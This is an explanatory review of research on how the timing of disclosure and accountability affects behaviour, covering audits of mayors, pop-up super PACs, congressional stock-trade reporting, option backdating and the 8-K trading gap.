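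Schillemans (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, adapted Tetlock's mock jury for people who make such judgements at work. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half suggesting mismanagement and half the opposite, and then estimated how likely the person was to be guilty. The first two samples were 86 students and 77 professional regulators. The regulators were more careful. Almost half of them made no mistakes when recalling the evidence, compared with 8% of the students.

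The notice that participants might have to explain their judgement had no detectable effect in either sample. Many had missed or ignored it among the other instructions. Schillemans then recruited 85 judges and other legal professionals and told some of them more forcefully that they would have to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. This group recalled more of the evidence correctly (p = 0.008) and made fewer errors (p = 0.027) than the others. Judging from the test statistics, the differences were about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. The warning had no significant effect on whether people weighed the arguments against each other or simply listed them.

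The result is encouraging, but Schillemans strengthened the warning only after a weaker one had failed. The experiment supports the claim that accountability can make professionals more careful. It does not test whether they need to learn of it before reading the evidence, because none of them received the warning afterward.

### Advisers who have a conflict of interest and advisers who can refuse one

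Governments often respond to conflicts of interest by requiring people to disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure, even those with stronger measures such as separating auditing from consulting. Experiments on whether disclosure works have produced seemingly contradictory results.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure could make advice worse. In their experiment, one participant guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for an accurate guess. Another gave advice and, in some conditions, earned more if the guess was high. Advisers with this conflict exaggerated more when the experimenters disclosed it, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

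Invented figures show how this can leave the recipient worse off. Suppose the jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24, and the recipient takes off $1 and guesses $23, which is $3 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28, and the recipient, now more suspicious, takes off $3 and guesses $25, which is $5 too high.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect the recipient to discount their advice, so they raise the figure to compensate. They may also feel morally free to pursue their own interest because the recipient has had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports their further experiments on both mechanisms.

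In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers refuse a conflict of interest, an option the original coin-jar experiment had not offered. Many refused when they knew the recipient would learn about the conflict, whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. They could then truthfully tell the recipient that they had no conflict.

The two results are compatible because disclosure affected different choices. In the 2005 experiment, the researchers imposed the conflict, so advisers could decide only how much to exaggerate. Disclosure could not prevent the conflict, and it seems to have made exaggeration easier to excuse. In the 2014 experiments, advisers considered the coming disclosure while deciding whether to accept the conflict, like a candidate in the earlier donation example who has yet to take the money.

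That explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate timing because they differed in whether advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. In a direct test, every adviser would choose between a conflicted and an unconflicted pay scheme, and researchers would tell half of them about the disclosure before the choice and half after it. If timing explains the results, advisers told beforehand should refuse the conflicted scheme much more often.

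The experiments suggest that a disclosure law already in force is more likely to help when the conflict of interest is avoidable. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation can't easily avoid a financial interest in recommending surgery, but can turn down a consulting fee from an implant maker.

#### Evidence from doctors and competing advisers

Laws on payments from drug companies to doctors give some idea of what happens outside the laboratory. Doctors know when they take the money that a record of it may later become public. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, summarise several studies of these laws. In states that required public posting, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose among those who had accepted more. A federal law of 2012 had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

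The simple model of the donation, in which disclosure deters people who have little to gain, fits the fall in small payments but does not explain the rise in larger ones. Companies may have redirected money to doctors who minded publicity less, or those doctors may have felt freer to accept it once the payments were public. A disclosure law in Massachusetts also reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug, but prescriptions fell for generic drugs as well as branded ones. That makes it hard to tell whether doctors were resisting the influence of particular companies or prescribing less overall. States chose whether to pass these laws, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

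Reputation may restrain advisers even without a disclosure rule. Deck and Tracy ran an experiment with several coin jars and gave advisers a reason to overstate the value of one. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of experiments in which disclosure helps, arguing that it works best in laboratory settings where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, a doctor may be biased without knowing it, and a patient has little chance of noticing. This is a serious objection to relying on patients to discount biased advice, but a weaker one to disclosure that leads doctors to refuse payments, because patients then have no bias from the payment to correct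 for.

### Politicians who expect voters to be told

Field experiments test disclosure on people whose careers depend on the audience. *Public Information Is an Incentive for Politicians*, by Banerjee, Enevoldsen, Pande and Walton, describes one such experiment in Delhi. In 2010, about two years before the municipal elections, researchers told randomly chosen councillors that a newspaper would report on their performance shortly before the vote. Among councillors from areas with many slums, those who expected a report spent more of their budgets on things that poor residents needed. In a related experiment, researchers gave councillors useful information about their wards that would not be made public, and the councillors did not respond to it. The prospect of publicity therefore seems to have mattered more than the information itself.

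The two years' notice was probably important, because if councillors had first heard of the report a week before the election, they could not have changed how they had spent the money. But the researchers did not compare different lengths of notice, so the experiment can't show how much is enough.

In Uganda, a local organisation prepared scorecards on politicians' performance and, starting early in the electoral term, gave them to the constituents of randomly chosen politicians. Grossman and Michelitch (2018), in *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections*, found that these politicians later performed better, but only in competitive constituencies, since those in safe seats had less to lose from a poor score. Giving voters information years before an election can therefore influence politicians who fear losing their seats. Even in competitive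 constituencies, the scorecards did not improve the public services that residents received, possibly because better performance by one politician is not enough to improve a school or a clinic.

In the 1970s, the FEC audited the campaign finances of a random 10% of US House members. Grose and Wood (2021), in *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators’ Election Outcomes and Behavior*, call this the only randomised experiment that a US agency has conducted on federal legislators and their voters. Audited members were more likely to retire than the others, and those who ran again faced closer races. Both effects were larger when the audit had found violations.

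An audit of past campaigns cannot change how members raised the money, but it came before members decided whether to run again and before voters decided whether to re-elect them. The retirements are harder to interpret than the closer races, because some members may have expected to lose while others may have wanted to avoid further scrutiny.

### Differences between these experiments and firms

Only a few of these experiments varied timing. The rest compared people who faced disclosure or accountability with people who did not.

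| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Did timing vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's mock jury; Tetlock and Kim | Participants learned that they must justify themselves before the evidence, after it or never | Yes, the timing of the warning |
| Mock judges in *Diverging Decisions?* | Judges gave reasons before or after the verdict | Yes, the timing of the explanation |
| Tetlock and colleagues | Participants wrote their thoughts before or after taking a stand, for different audiences | Yes, the timing of the writing |
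| Schillemans | Professionals expected to explain themselves or did not | No |
| Cain and colleagues | Recipients knew about the adviser's conflict or did not | No |
| Sah and Loewenstein | Advisers who could refuse a conflict faced disclosure or did not | No |
| Delhi report cards | Councillors expected a published report or did not | No |
| Ugandan scorecards | Constituents received scorecards or did not | No |
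| Grose and Wood | The FEC audited members or did not | No |

None of the field experiments compared disclosure before an election with disclosure after it. Audits of local governments in Brazil and Puerto Rico allow that comparison because some reports came out before an election and others after it.

Students in a laboratory are poor substitutes for a firm's managers because they read the evidence, make the judgement and explain it themselves. In a large company, one team may run the tests, executives may make the decision and lawyers may edit the report. A writer who took no part in the decision may feel less need to defend it, but could still write a one-sided account to please the executives.

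A closer comparison is *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. An employee may answer to managers and clients, who don't necessarily want what readers of a public report want.

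Councillors resemble firms more closely than students do, since they control budgets, have years to adapt and can suffer losses if the public disapproves. The Ugandan result suggests that disclosure may also have more effect on firms whose customers can easily go elsewhere. But the Delhi councillors could not move the publication date or stop the newspaper from examining their records, and the laboratory participants had no such options either. The results are therefore evidence of how people think and behave when they cannot escape disclosure, and they probably overstate how much a firm would change its conduct if it could avoid disclosing.

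## Disclosure before and after elections

Mayors had less warning of local audits in Brazil than in Puerto Rico. Brazil chose towns by lottery, so mayors could not know that auditors were coming. Puerto Rico audits towns in a fixed order, so mayors can plan around the date. The Brazilian audits therefore mainly show how voters respond to a report released before an election, while the Puerto Rican audits also show how mayors respond when they expect a report.

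### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money. It drew the names about once a month, alongside the national lottery, from municipalities with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants. Ten to fifteen auditors then spent about ten days in each place, checking accounts, inspecting public works and hearing complaints from residents. The government posted a summary of the findings online and sent it to the media.

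Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 municipalities with first-term mayors who could stand again in the municipal elections of October 2004. Auditors reported on 205 of them before the elections and on the other 168 afterwards. The two groups were similar in income, literacy and past election results, and auditors found similar amounts of corruption in both.

Ferraz and Finan measured corruption by counting cases of rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated bills. One town, for example, paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, judging by similar projects.

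Publishing the report before the election helped clean mayors and hurt corrupt ones. When a report came out before the vote, about 53% of mayors with no violations won re-election, compared with about 20% of those with three. When it came out afterwards, the rate stayed close to 40% at almost every level of corruption. Because the gains and losses largely offset each other, mayors whose reports came out before the election were on average only 3.6 percentage points less likely to win re-election, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

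Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate is that publishing a report before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points if it listed two violations, and by almost 14 points if it listed three. Local radio made the effect stronger. In municipalities with one AM station, a report of two violations reduced the mayor's chances by 11 points, and in places with local radio, a report of no violations raised them by 17 points.

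The lottery makes the general pattern credible, but the number of votes lost to a given violation is uncertain. When Ferraz and Finan fitted a straight line to all 373 municipalities, the effect of each additional violation was not statistically significant. It became significant only at the 10% level, and only after they left out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. A curve fitted to the full sample gave a loss of 17.7 points for three violations (p = 0.03).

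The auditors examined spending from 2001 to 2003, most of it from before the programme existed, so the prospect of an audit could not have deterred most of the corruption they found. But Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced a municipality's later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. In their model, most of the reduction comes from mayors' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election. An audit report published after an election can therefore still deter corruption if it may lead to prosecution.

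### Mayors who know when the report is due

Puerto Rico's Office of the Comptroller audits all 78 municipalities in a fixed order, usually returning to each after three to six years. Elections take place every four years, so a municipality's report may come out before or after an election. In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose reports came out before an election.

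Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023), in *Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance*, studied a longer period, from 1987 to 2014. They compared reports released in the two years before an election with those released in the two years after it. Pre-election reports averaged 0.24 corrupt violations attributed to the mayor or vice-mayor, and post-election reports averaged 0.80. The same groups of municipalities had shown no clear difference in the two previous electoral terms.

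Like the Delhi councillors who expected a newspaper report, these mayors seem to have behaved better because they knew voters would hear about their record. The study counts only violations that auditors found, so some mayors may instead have hidden corruption more carefully. But the auditors also inspect building works and interview residents, so tidier paperwork alone probably does not explain a gap of 70%.

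The improvement had disappeared by the next audit, when municipalities whose previous report had come out before an election were no less corrupt than the others, although their mayors had won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits help voters choose politicians who are "responsive but corruptible". Voters can learn from a clean report that the mayor behaved well, but not whether the mayor is honest or was only being careful before the election. Once re-elected, a mayor who was only being careful can rely on a good reputation and has less reason for restraint. In their 2016 article, they therefore recommend publishing audits shortly before elections and continuing such programmes over the long term.

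Audits in one place also seem to have affected mayors nearby. Bobonis and colleagues estimate that when two thirds of neighbouring municipalities had a report due before the election, violations by a municipality's own mayor or vice-mayor rose by 34%, and by 51% among leaders who had served more than one term. They attribute this to mayors caring how they compare with other mayors, since honesty earns a mayor less credit as neighbours become less corrupt. Other explanations are possible, but if the estimate is right, the whole programme reduced corruption by less than the comparison between individual municipalities suggests.

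Mayors in neither place could choose when the report came out. Groups that pay for election advertising in the United States have more control over timing.

### Super PACs that name their donors after the vote

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. It must name its donors in regular reports to the FEC. A "pop-up" super PAC raises and spends its money so late that the first report naming its donors is due after the vote. This is usually legal, and it works as follows:

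1. The last report before an election covers money received up to the 20th day before the vote.
2. Political operatives register a new committee after that date, or register it earlier but wait until then to raise and spend money.
3. The committee pays for advertising in the last weeks of the campaign. Each advertisement carries the committee's name, which may mean nothing to voters.
4. The committee names its donors in its next regular report, after the election.

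The White Mountain PAC followed this pattern in New Hampshire's Republican Senate primary on 13 September 2022. The cut-off, 20 days before the primary, was 24 August. The committee registered on 30 August and spent more than $4.6 million supporting one candidate, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Secret Spending Keeps Popping Up in Our Elections*. Its first donor report came on 15 October and listed $4.8 million from the Senate Leadership Fund, a national Republican group, and $2 million from Timothy Mellon, a wealthy Wyoming donor.

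Federal law also requires quick reports of large independent spending, within 48 hours for most of the campaign and within 24 hours near the end. These reports show how much the committee spent, whom it paid and which candidate it supported or opposed, but they do not list a super PAC's donors. A journalist in New Hampshire could have learned before the primary that White Mountain PAC was spending millions of dollars, but not who had supplied the money.

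ProPublica (2018) and Politico used FEC data to measure spending by super PACs that first disclosed their donors after the vote. Such super PACs spent $9 million on the 2016 congressional primaries and more than $15.6 million on the 2018 primaries and special elections. These totals somewhat overstate the increase because only the later one includes special elections, and neither is given as a share of all super PAC spending.

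ProPublica and Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, describe several earlier cases. The most recent case in the table comes from Campaign Legal Center's *"Pop-up" Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark*.

| Committee | Contest | Amount spent | When it named donors | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Families PAC | Republican Senate primary, West Virginia, 2018 | $1.3 million | After the primary | Allies of the Republican Senate leader |
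| Red and Gold | Republican Senate primary, Arizona, 2018 | $1.7 million | About three weeks after the primary | Mainly Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic group |
| Carolina Blue | Democratic Senate primary, North Carolina, 2020 | Over $4.5 million | Weeks after the vote | Senate Majority PAC |
| Faith and Power PAC | Democratic Senate primary, North Carolina, 2020 | About $2.9 million | Weeks after the vote | Senate Leadership Fund |
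| Lead Left | Two Democratic primaries, Texas and Pennsylvania, 2026 | Over $3.1 million | 20 June 2026, after the primaries | Conservative Americans PAC, a Republican-aligned group |

In three of these cases, one party's supporters secretly paid to influence the other party's primary, apparently to help a candidate they thought would be easier to beat. Primary voters cannot use party labels to choose between candidates, so the source of an advertisement may matter more to them than it would in a general election. Democrats who saw Lead Left's advertisements might well have reacted differently if they had known Republicans paid for them.

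Red and Gold varied the usual method by telling the FEC, soon after registering, that it would report monthly, which moved its first donor report to 20 September 2018, after the primary. A committee can also buy advertising on credit and raise the money later. Me Too Ohio, a super PAC that opposed an Ohio senator in 2018, listed $27,004 of debt and no donors in its October report. It disclosed $220,000 in contributions later that month, before the election, but did not disclose another $425,000 until December.

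#### Evidence that the delay is deliberate

Late campaign money is weak evidence, on its own, that anyone was trying to avoid a disclosure deadline. Tom Casten, who funded a super PAC that supported his son in a close Illinois primary in 2018, told ProPublica that he had not asked for delayed disclosure. The super PAC sent its mailings and made its calls in the last week before the vote, perhaps because the money seemed most useful then.

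The evidence is stronger when an established group pays for a new committee. The Senate Leadership Fund could have bought the New Hampshire advertisements itself, but each one would have carried its name. By giving the money to White Mountain PAC, it kept its name off the advertisements and out of public reports until after the primary. Mountain Families PAC closed after revealing who was behind it, which suggests that its backers had little more use for it.

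Creating a new committee costs little compared with the sums it can spend, so under the earlier donation model, people are likely to avoid disclosure. The public record cannot show how often this happens, because it does not include donors who decide not to give.

A committee can also break the rules by filing late. In 2026 the super PAC Kentucky 4th PAC spent nearly $6.7 million on advertisements attacking a challenger in a Republican House primary, but did not file the report due before the vote. It filed weeks after the primary, after Campaign Legal Center had filed a complaint. The report listed one donor, a company founded three days before the committee registered. Campaign Legal Center alleges that the company was an illegal front for the real donors, whom the public still cannot identify.

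### Shorter windows and continuous reporting

Candidates' campaigns are less able to use this tactic because they must file 48-hour notices of late contributions of $1,000 or more. Campaign Legal Center proposes a similar rule for super PACs that would cover all contributions they receive within a month of an election in which they spend money. It also wants new committees to keep their original reporting schedule through that election, which would have stopped Red and Gold from switching to monthly reports.

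A 48-hour rule would have revealed the donors behind most of the committees in the table before the vote, because those donors gave under their own names after the reporting deadline. It would not have identified whoever was behind the company that funded Kentucky 4th PAC. A shorter window only makes the name on the payment public sooner, so identifying the original donors would also require a law making committees trace money back to its source. Otherwise, donors who now avoid disclosure before the vote by giving after the deadline may start using shell companies.

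Australia has gone further towards continuous disclosure, in which parties report donations throughout the year instead of at a few fixed dates. Under the old federal rules, parties reported once a year and the electoral commission published the returns the following February. Voters in the May 2022 election therefore couldn't see who had donated during the campaign until February 2023. Queensland has required reports within seven business days since 2017 and later shortened the window to 24 hours just before an election. In 2025 the federal parliament voted to replace annual reports with monthly ones, which become weekly and then daily around elections.

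Frequent reports remove most of the gap between reports in which a pop-up committee operates. It is harder to establish whether they also discourage questionable donations. Queensland banned donations from property developers soon after it introduced the faster reports, so either measure could explain a change in who gave money.

### Stock trades by members of Congress

When US legislators trade shares, their disclosure deadline is tied to each trade rather than to the election. The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012 requires members of Congress to report a trade within 30 days of learning about it, and no later than 45 days after it took place. The usual fee for a late report is $200.

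Even a member who obeys the law can keep some trades from voters until after an election. For the election of 3 November 2026, a member who made a trade on 5 October and knew about it immediately had until 4 November to report it. If a broker made the trade and the member learned of it later, the 45-day limit allowed a trade from as early as 20 September to be reported on 4 November. A member who wants to hide an earlier trade can file late. The late fee is too small to be likely to influence someone who fears losing an election, and it does not grow much with the delay, unlike the daily penalty for closing a merger too early.

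In *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, Song, Hutton and Shu examined trades from 2013 to 2023. They found that members of Congress running for re-election avoided disclosing trades before Election Day that were profitable or might suggest inside information. The researchers paid particular attention to large trades and to trades in defence, finance, health care and energy, where a legislator's work might give useful knowledge.

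Retiring members offer a useful comparison because they face the same deadline but are not seeking re-election. If they delayed reporting the same kinds of trade at the same point in the calendar, busy staff or complicated brokerage accounts would be a better explanation than fear of voters. The comparison is imperfect because retiring members may also care less about filing on time.

A trade can embarrass a legislator even if it is legal and unprofitable. *Capital in the Capitol*, which covers trades by all members of Congress and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023, found that legislators' portfolios on average did no better than the market and sometimes did worse. Congress as a whole therefore probably does not earn large profits from inside information. This finding is consistent with the evidence of selective delay, because members could still wait until after an election to disclose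 their few successful trades. The poor average also does not show whether the STOCK Act deterred anyone, and earlier research had already found little evidence that legislators beat the market.

Disclosure may still have damaged trust in Congress. According to a Semafor column (2026), the Act strengthened the popular belief that many lawmakers get rich from inside information. Voters can see that a member bought shares in a company, but they cannot tell from a list of trades whether the member knew something other investors did not.

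### Donors who may be deterred or harassed

The main argument against earlier and broader disclosure of donations is that it discourages people from taking part in politics. After California voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage in 2008, opponents of the ban used public records to map the homes and workplaces of people who had donated to the campaign for the ban. Donors reported death threats, vandalism and boycotts of their businesses.

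In *Political Participation and Civic Courage*, La Raja (2013) tested the effect of publicity by surveying 1,000 American adults. The survey asked how much they would consider giving, from nothing to $2,500, to a local candidate who shared their views. Some respondents saw only the question. Others also read that names appear on the internet for all donors, only for those who give more than $50, or only for those who give more than $100.

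People whose views differed sharply from those of their family, colleagues and neighbours reacted most strongly to disclosure. According to La Raja (2015), in *Campaign finance laws that make small donations public may lead to fewer people contributing*, the share of this group willing to donate fell by 51% if all donors would be named publicly, and by 38% if only those giving more than $100 would be named. Respondents overall also chose smaller amounts to stay anonymous. With a disclosure threshold of $50, the average donation fell from $80 to $32.

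The effects are large, but respondents described what they might do and did not have to spend any money. The group with very different views must also have been small, since the survey divided 1,000 people among four versions of the question. Real donors may be harder to deter than survey respondents because they support a candidate strongly enough to give.

Candidates seem to worry that disclosure will deter donors. *Disclosing disclosure* (2014) describes a planned field experiment that would have told potential donors that their details would appear online. It never took place because congressional candidates in 2012 feared scaring donors away. Their reluctance shows what campaigns expected, but not how donors would have reacted.

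Evidence from actual donations suggests a much smaller effect. Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer studied 175,000 contributions to state campaigns between 2000 and 2008, comparing 14 states that strengthened their disclosure rules with five that did not. According to the Public Affairs Council's *Does Public Disclosure Chill Campaign Contributions?*, donors in the states that strengthened their rules were about two to five percentage points less likely to give again. This is better evidence of the overall effect than a survey about hypothetical donations, but the average could conceal a larger effect on donors with unpopular views, who are most at risk of harassment.

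Neither study varied when names became public. La Raja compared mentioning publicity with not mentioning it, while Wood and Spencer compared stronger rules with unchanged ones. An earlier deadline would still keep private the names that the law protects, but it would expose other donors sooner, when opponents are more likely to be angry about the campaign. Waiting until after the vote also offers little protection. In California, the news media reported much of the intimidation after the election.

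Frequent reporting also burdens small groups. A national super PAC can pay an accountant to file every day, but a few volunteers campaigning on a local issue may struggle to understand the forms and fear a fine for an honest mistake. A legislature that shortened the reporting window for everyone could drive some of these small groups out of politics without revealing much that voters would want to know.

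Applying the shortest deadlines only to large donations reduces both problems. La Raja suggests concentrating on big donors and giving voters useful information about the rest without naming individuals. A 48-hour rule for gifts above $100,000 would probably have revealed both of White Mountain PAC's main funders before the New Hampshire primary. It would not have affected anyone in La Raja's survey, where the largest possible donation was $2,500.

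## What happened when financial reporting deadlines changed

Until 2002, US executives could wait months to disclose some of the share options they received, and some companies used the delay to put a false date on the grant. That year the SEC cut the limit to two business days, so researchers could compare grants made before and after the change. The difference was visible in share prices, which makes this one of the clearest tests of a shorter reporting window.

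### Option grants with a date chosen in hindsight

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Companies usually set it at the market price on the day of the grant, so the executive gains only if the shares rise afterwards. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company that did this did not have to record the options as an expense.

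Backdating a stock option means recording its grant date as an earlier day when the share price was low. Suppose a company's shares fell to $25 on 10 April and recovered to $35 by 31 May, when the board gave its chief executive 100,000 options. An honest exercise price would be $35. If the company recorded the grant date as 10 April instead, the exercise price would be $25, and the options would already be worth $1 million to the executive.

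Backdating was easy to hide under the old deadline, which was often 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. For a company whose year ended in December, a grant supposedly made in April might not be reported until the following February, and the report would not show that the board had acted in May. Under the two-day rule, which took effect on 29 August 2002, a report filed on 31 May for a grant dated 10 April would be obviously late.

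If companies pick dates when the price was low, share prices should on average fall before the recorded date and rise after it. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, looked for this pattern under both rules. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that general market movements do not explain, and left out grants that companies seemed to have scheduled in advance.

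| Grants to chief executives | Abnormal return over the 30 trading days up to the grant | Abnormal return over the 30 trading days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule, larger companies | −5.6% | +3.7% |
| New rule, larger companies | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| New rule, smaller companies | −1.8% | +3.9% |
| New rule, filed within one trading day | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| New rule, filed after two trading days | −1.2% | +1.9% |
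| New rule, filed after three trading days | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| New rule, filed later still | −3.1% | +7.3% |

Most of the pattern disappeared among larger companies, where the average abnormal return on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%. Heron and Lie had no figures for smaller companies under the old rule, so they could not tell how much the change affected those companies.

A weakness of the comparison over time is that other things changed besides the deadline. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made investors and regulators more suspicious by 2002, which might have discouraged backdating regardless of the deadline. Share prices were also less volatile in 2003 and 2004 than in the preceding years, which reduced what a company could gain by choosing a date in hindsight.

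Neither explanation accounts as easily for the differences between prompt and late filers, because all of those grants took place under the new rule. Share prices showed no significant pattern when executives filed within a day. When they filed on the second day, the price dipped on the recorded grant date and rose by 0.69% the next day, which is consistent with the roughly one day by which they could have backdated the grant. The pattern was strongest when executives filed more than three days after the grant, with shares rising for weeks after the grant date.

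These results also count against two explanations that earlier researchers had proposed. Boards might grant options just before they expect good news, or executives might hold good news back until after a grant. Either practice would raise the share price after a grant even if the company reported it the same day. Share prices did not rise after grants at the companies that filed most promptly, which suggests that neither practice was common enough to matter much.

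About a fifth of the 3,735 grants under the new rule were reported after the two-day deadline. Some of these may have been prompt reports of backdated grants, because the company supplies the grant date while the SEC records the filing date. If a board meets on the 20th and picks the 6th as its grant date, a form filed on the 20th will appear to have been filed two weeks after the grant. Heron and Lie concluded that to eliminate backdating, the SEC would have to enforce the deadline and require reports on the day of the grant or the day after.

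Later investigations found serious misconduct that the old delay had hidden. In June 2003, the SEC alleged that the software company Peregrine Systems had looked back between quarterly board meetings for the day with the lowest stock price and understated its expenses by about $90 million. Investigators found 49 backdated option grants at Mercury Interactive between 1996 and 2002.

The shorter window had an unusually direct effect on backdating, which depends on hindsight. An executive who must report within two days has only two days of hindsight to use. The new deadline could therefore work even if no investor read the forms, provided that companies met it. The donor reports and trade reports discussed earlier deter people only if an audience reads them and reacts.

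### Trading in the gap before companies report events

US listed companies must report events such as major contracts on Form 8-K, which is also used for serious cyber incidents. They have four business days, so a contract signed on a Monday may not be disclosed until Friday. Until 1977, companies could wait as long as 40 days. In 2002 the SEC proposed a deadline of two business days, but law firms and investment banks objected, and in 2004 it settled on four.

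Between an event and its disclosure, directors and executives know something that most investors don't. Cohen, Jackson and Mitts (2015), in *The 8-K Trading Gap*, found 15,419 reports filed between 2004 and 2014 for which insiders had traded after the event and before the company disclosed it. They compared the return on each trade with the market's return, up to the day after the report.

Insiders beat the market by 0.42% per trade on average, but that figure includes option exercises and other transactions that reveal little about what the insider expected. When insiders bought shares on the open market with their own money, they beat the market by 1.63%. These purchases are more suspicious because executives already depend heavily on their company's fortunes and have little reason to add to that risk. The price moved in their favour after about 57% of these purchases, a rate that would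 almost never occur by chance over so many trades.

Insiders earned 0.20% on trades made during gaps of one or two days between an event and its report, and 0.54% during gaps of three days or more. This does not prove that a shorter deadline would cut their profits by the same amount, because a longer gap also gives the price more days to move. Small companies also take longer to report, and their insiders may have other advantages over the market. The largest tenth of companies filed more than half of their reports on the day of the event.

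Executives usually know a great deal about their company, so they might have made the same profits without knowing about the undisclosed event. To check, Cohen and colleagues looked at 4,692 reports of new agreements with customers or suppliers, which are usually good news. Someone who knew only about the agreement, bought shares the day it was made and sold them just before the company announced it would have beaten the market by 0.35%. Insiders were also more than 20% more likely to buy shares on the open market between an agreement and its announcement than at other times.

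This is good evidence that the gap contains valuable information, but weaker evidence that the gap causes insiders to profit. Cohen and colleagues did not compare these trades with the same insiders' profits at other times. They also could not tell whether insiders took advantage of a delay that would have happened anyway or delayed the report so that they could trade. A profitable trade also does not prove a crime, because legality depends partly on what the insider knew and intended. When the coming report concerned a legal dispute, insiders' trades did worse than the market.

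If the gap were eliminated and a company had to announce a contract at the moment of signing, an executive who wanted to trade on it could postpone the signing. An alternative is to give companies time to write an accurate report but ban insiders from trading until the company publishes it. Many companies already ban insiders from trading around quarterly results, and Cohen and colleagues suggest extending these bans to other events. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills on the subject, and Robert Jackson, who co-wrote the study, called for action in 2019 while serving as an SEC commissioner, according to Mondaq's *Bills introduced to address 8-K trading gap*.

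### Choosing a quiet day for bad news

A window of several days also lets a company choose which day to release its news. If something goes wrong on a Wednesday, a window of four business days runs until the following Tuesday, so the company can publish on Friday afternoon, when investors may be paying less attention. In a 2015 working paper cited by Cohen and colleagues, Marina Niessner found that managers were more likely to file negative news on Fridays and before national holidays.

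It is uncertain whether companies can soften the market's response by choosing when to publish their results. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2009) found that share prices initially responded 15% less to results published on a Friday than on other weekdays, and that more of the response came later, as would be expected if investors were distracted.

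Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) disputed that explanation in *Are Friday Announcements Special?* Companies that publish on Fridays differ from other companies, and investors respond less to their announcements on other weekdays too. Once the researchers allowed for this, the apparent effect of Friday disappeared. DeHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) found in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* that managers tended to report bad news on Fridays, but investors did not pay less attention then. Attention did fall when companies reported after the market had closed or on days when many others were reporting, and managers favoured those times for bad news as well.

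The evidence that managers try to publish at quiet times is therefore stronger than the evidence that Friday is a quiet time. A shorter window would give them fewer days to choose from, but they could still publish in the evening.

### Activist investors' purchases before disclosure

The deadline for disclosing large shareholdings is harder to judge, because the investors who benefit from a delay may also benefit other shareholders. An activist investor buys a stake in a company and presses its managers to change course. The share price usually rises when the market learns of the stake, so the activist wants to buy as much as possible first. Anyone who sells before the disclosure misses the rise. But if activists had to disclose their stakes immediately, they would earn less and might start fewer campaigns, which would mean fewer of these price rises for all shareholders.

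A 1968 law gave investors ten days to disclose that they had acquired more than 5% of a US listed company if they might seek to influence it. In 2011 the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz asked the SEC to cut the deadline to one day, arguing that computerised trading let investors build large stakes before anybody noticed.

Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2013) tested the law firm's claims in *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors*, using about 2,000 disclosures by activist hedge funds between 1994 and 2007. The funds did use the delay, with about 45% filing between the eighth and tenth day and another 10% filing late. But they typically disclosed a stake of only 6.3%, and this figure had not grown over time, although the firm's argument implied that it had.

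Funds that waited longer to disclose did not end up with larger stakes. The median stake was 7.4% for funds that filed within a day of crossing the 5% threshold and 6.2% for those that took eight to ten days. Trading in the company's shares was about 400% above normal on the day the fund crossed the threshold and then fell quickly. Bebchuk and colleagues inferred that funds did most of their extra buying on that day and the next, so even a one-day deadline might prevent little of it.

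They opposed the proposal partly because earlier disclosure would give managers more time to adopt a "poison pill" while an activist's stake was still small. This defence makes it prohibitively expensive for an investor to buy more than a set share of the company. Of 805 companies with one, 76% had set the limit at 15% or lower. If managers adopted one early, shareholders who wanted to sell to the activist at a higher price would lose the chance.

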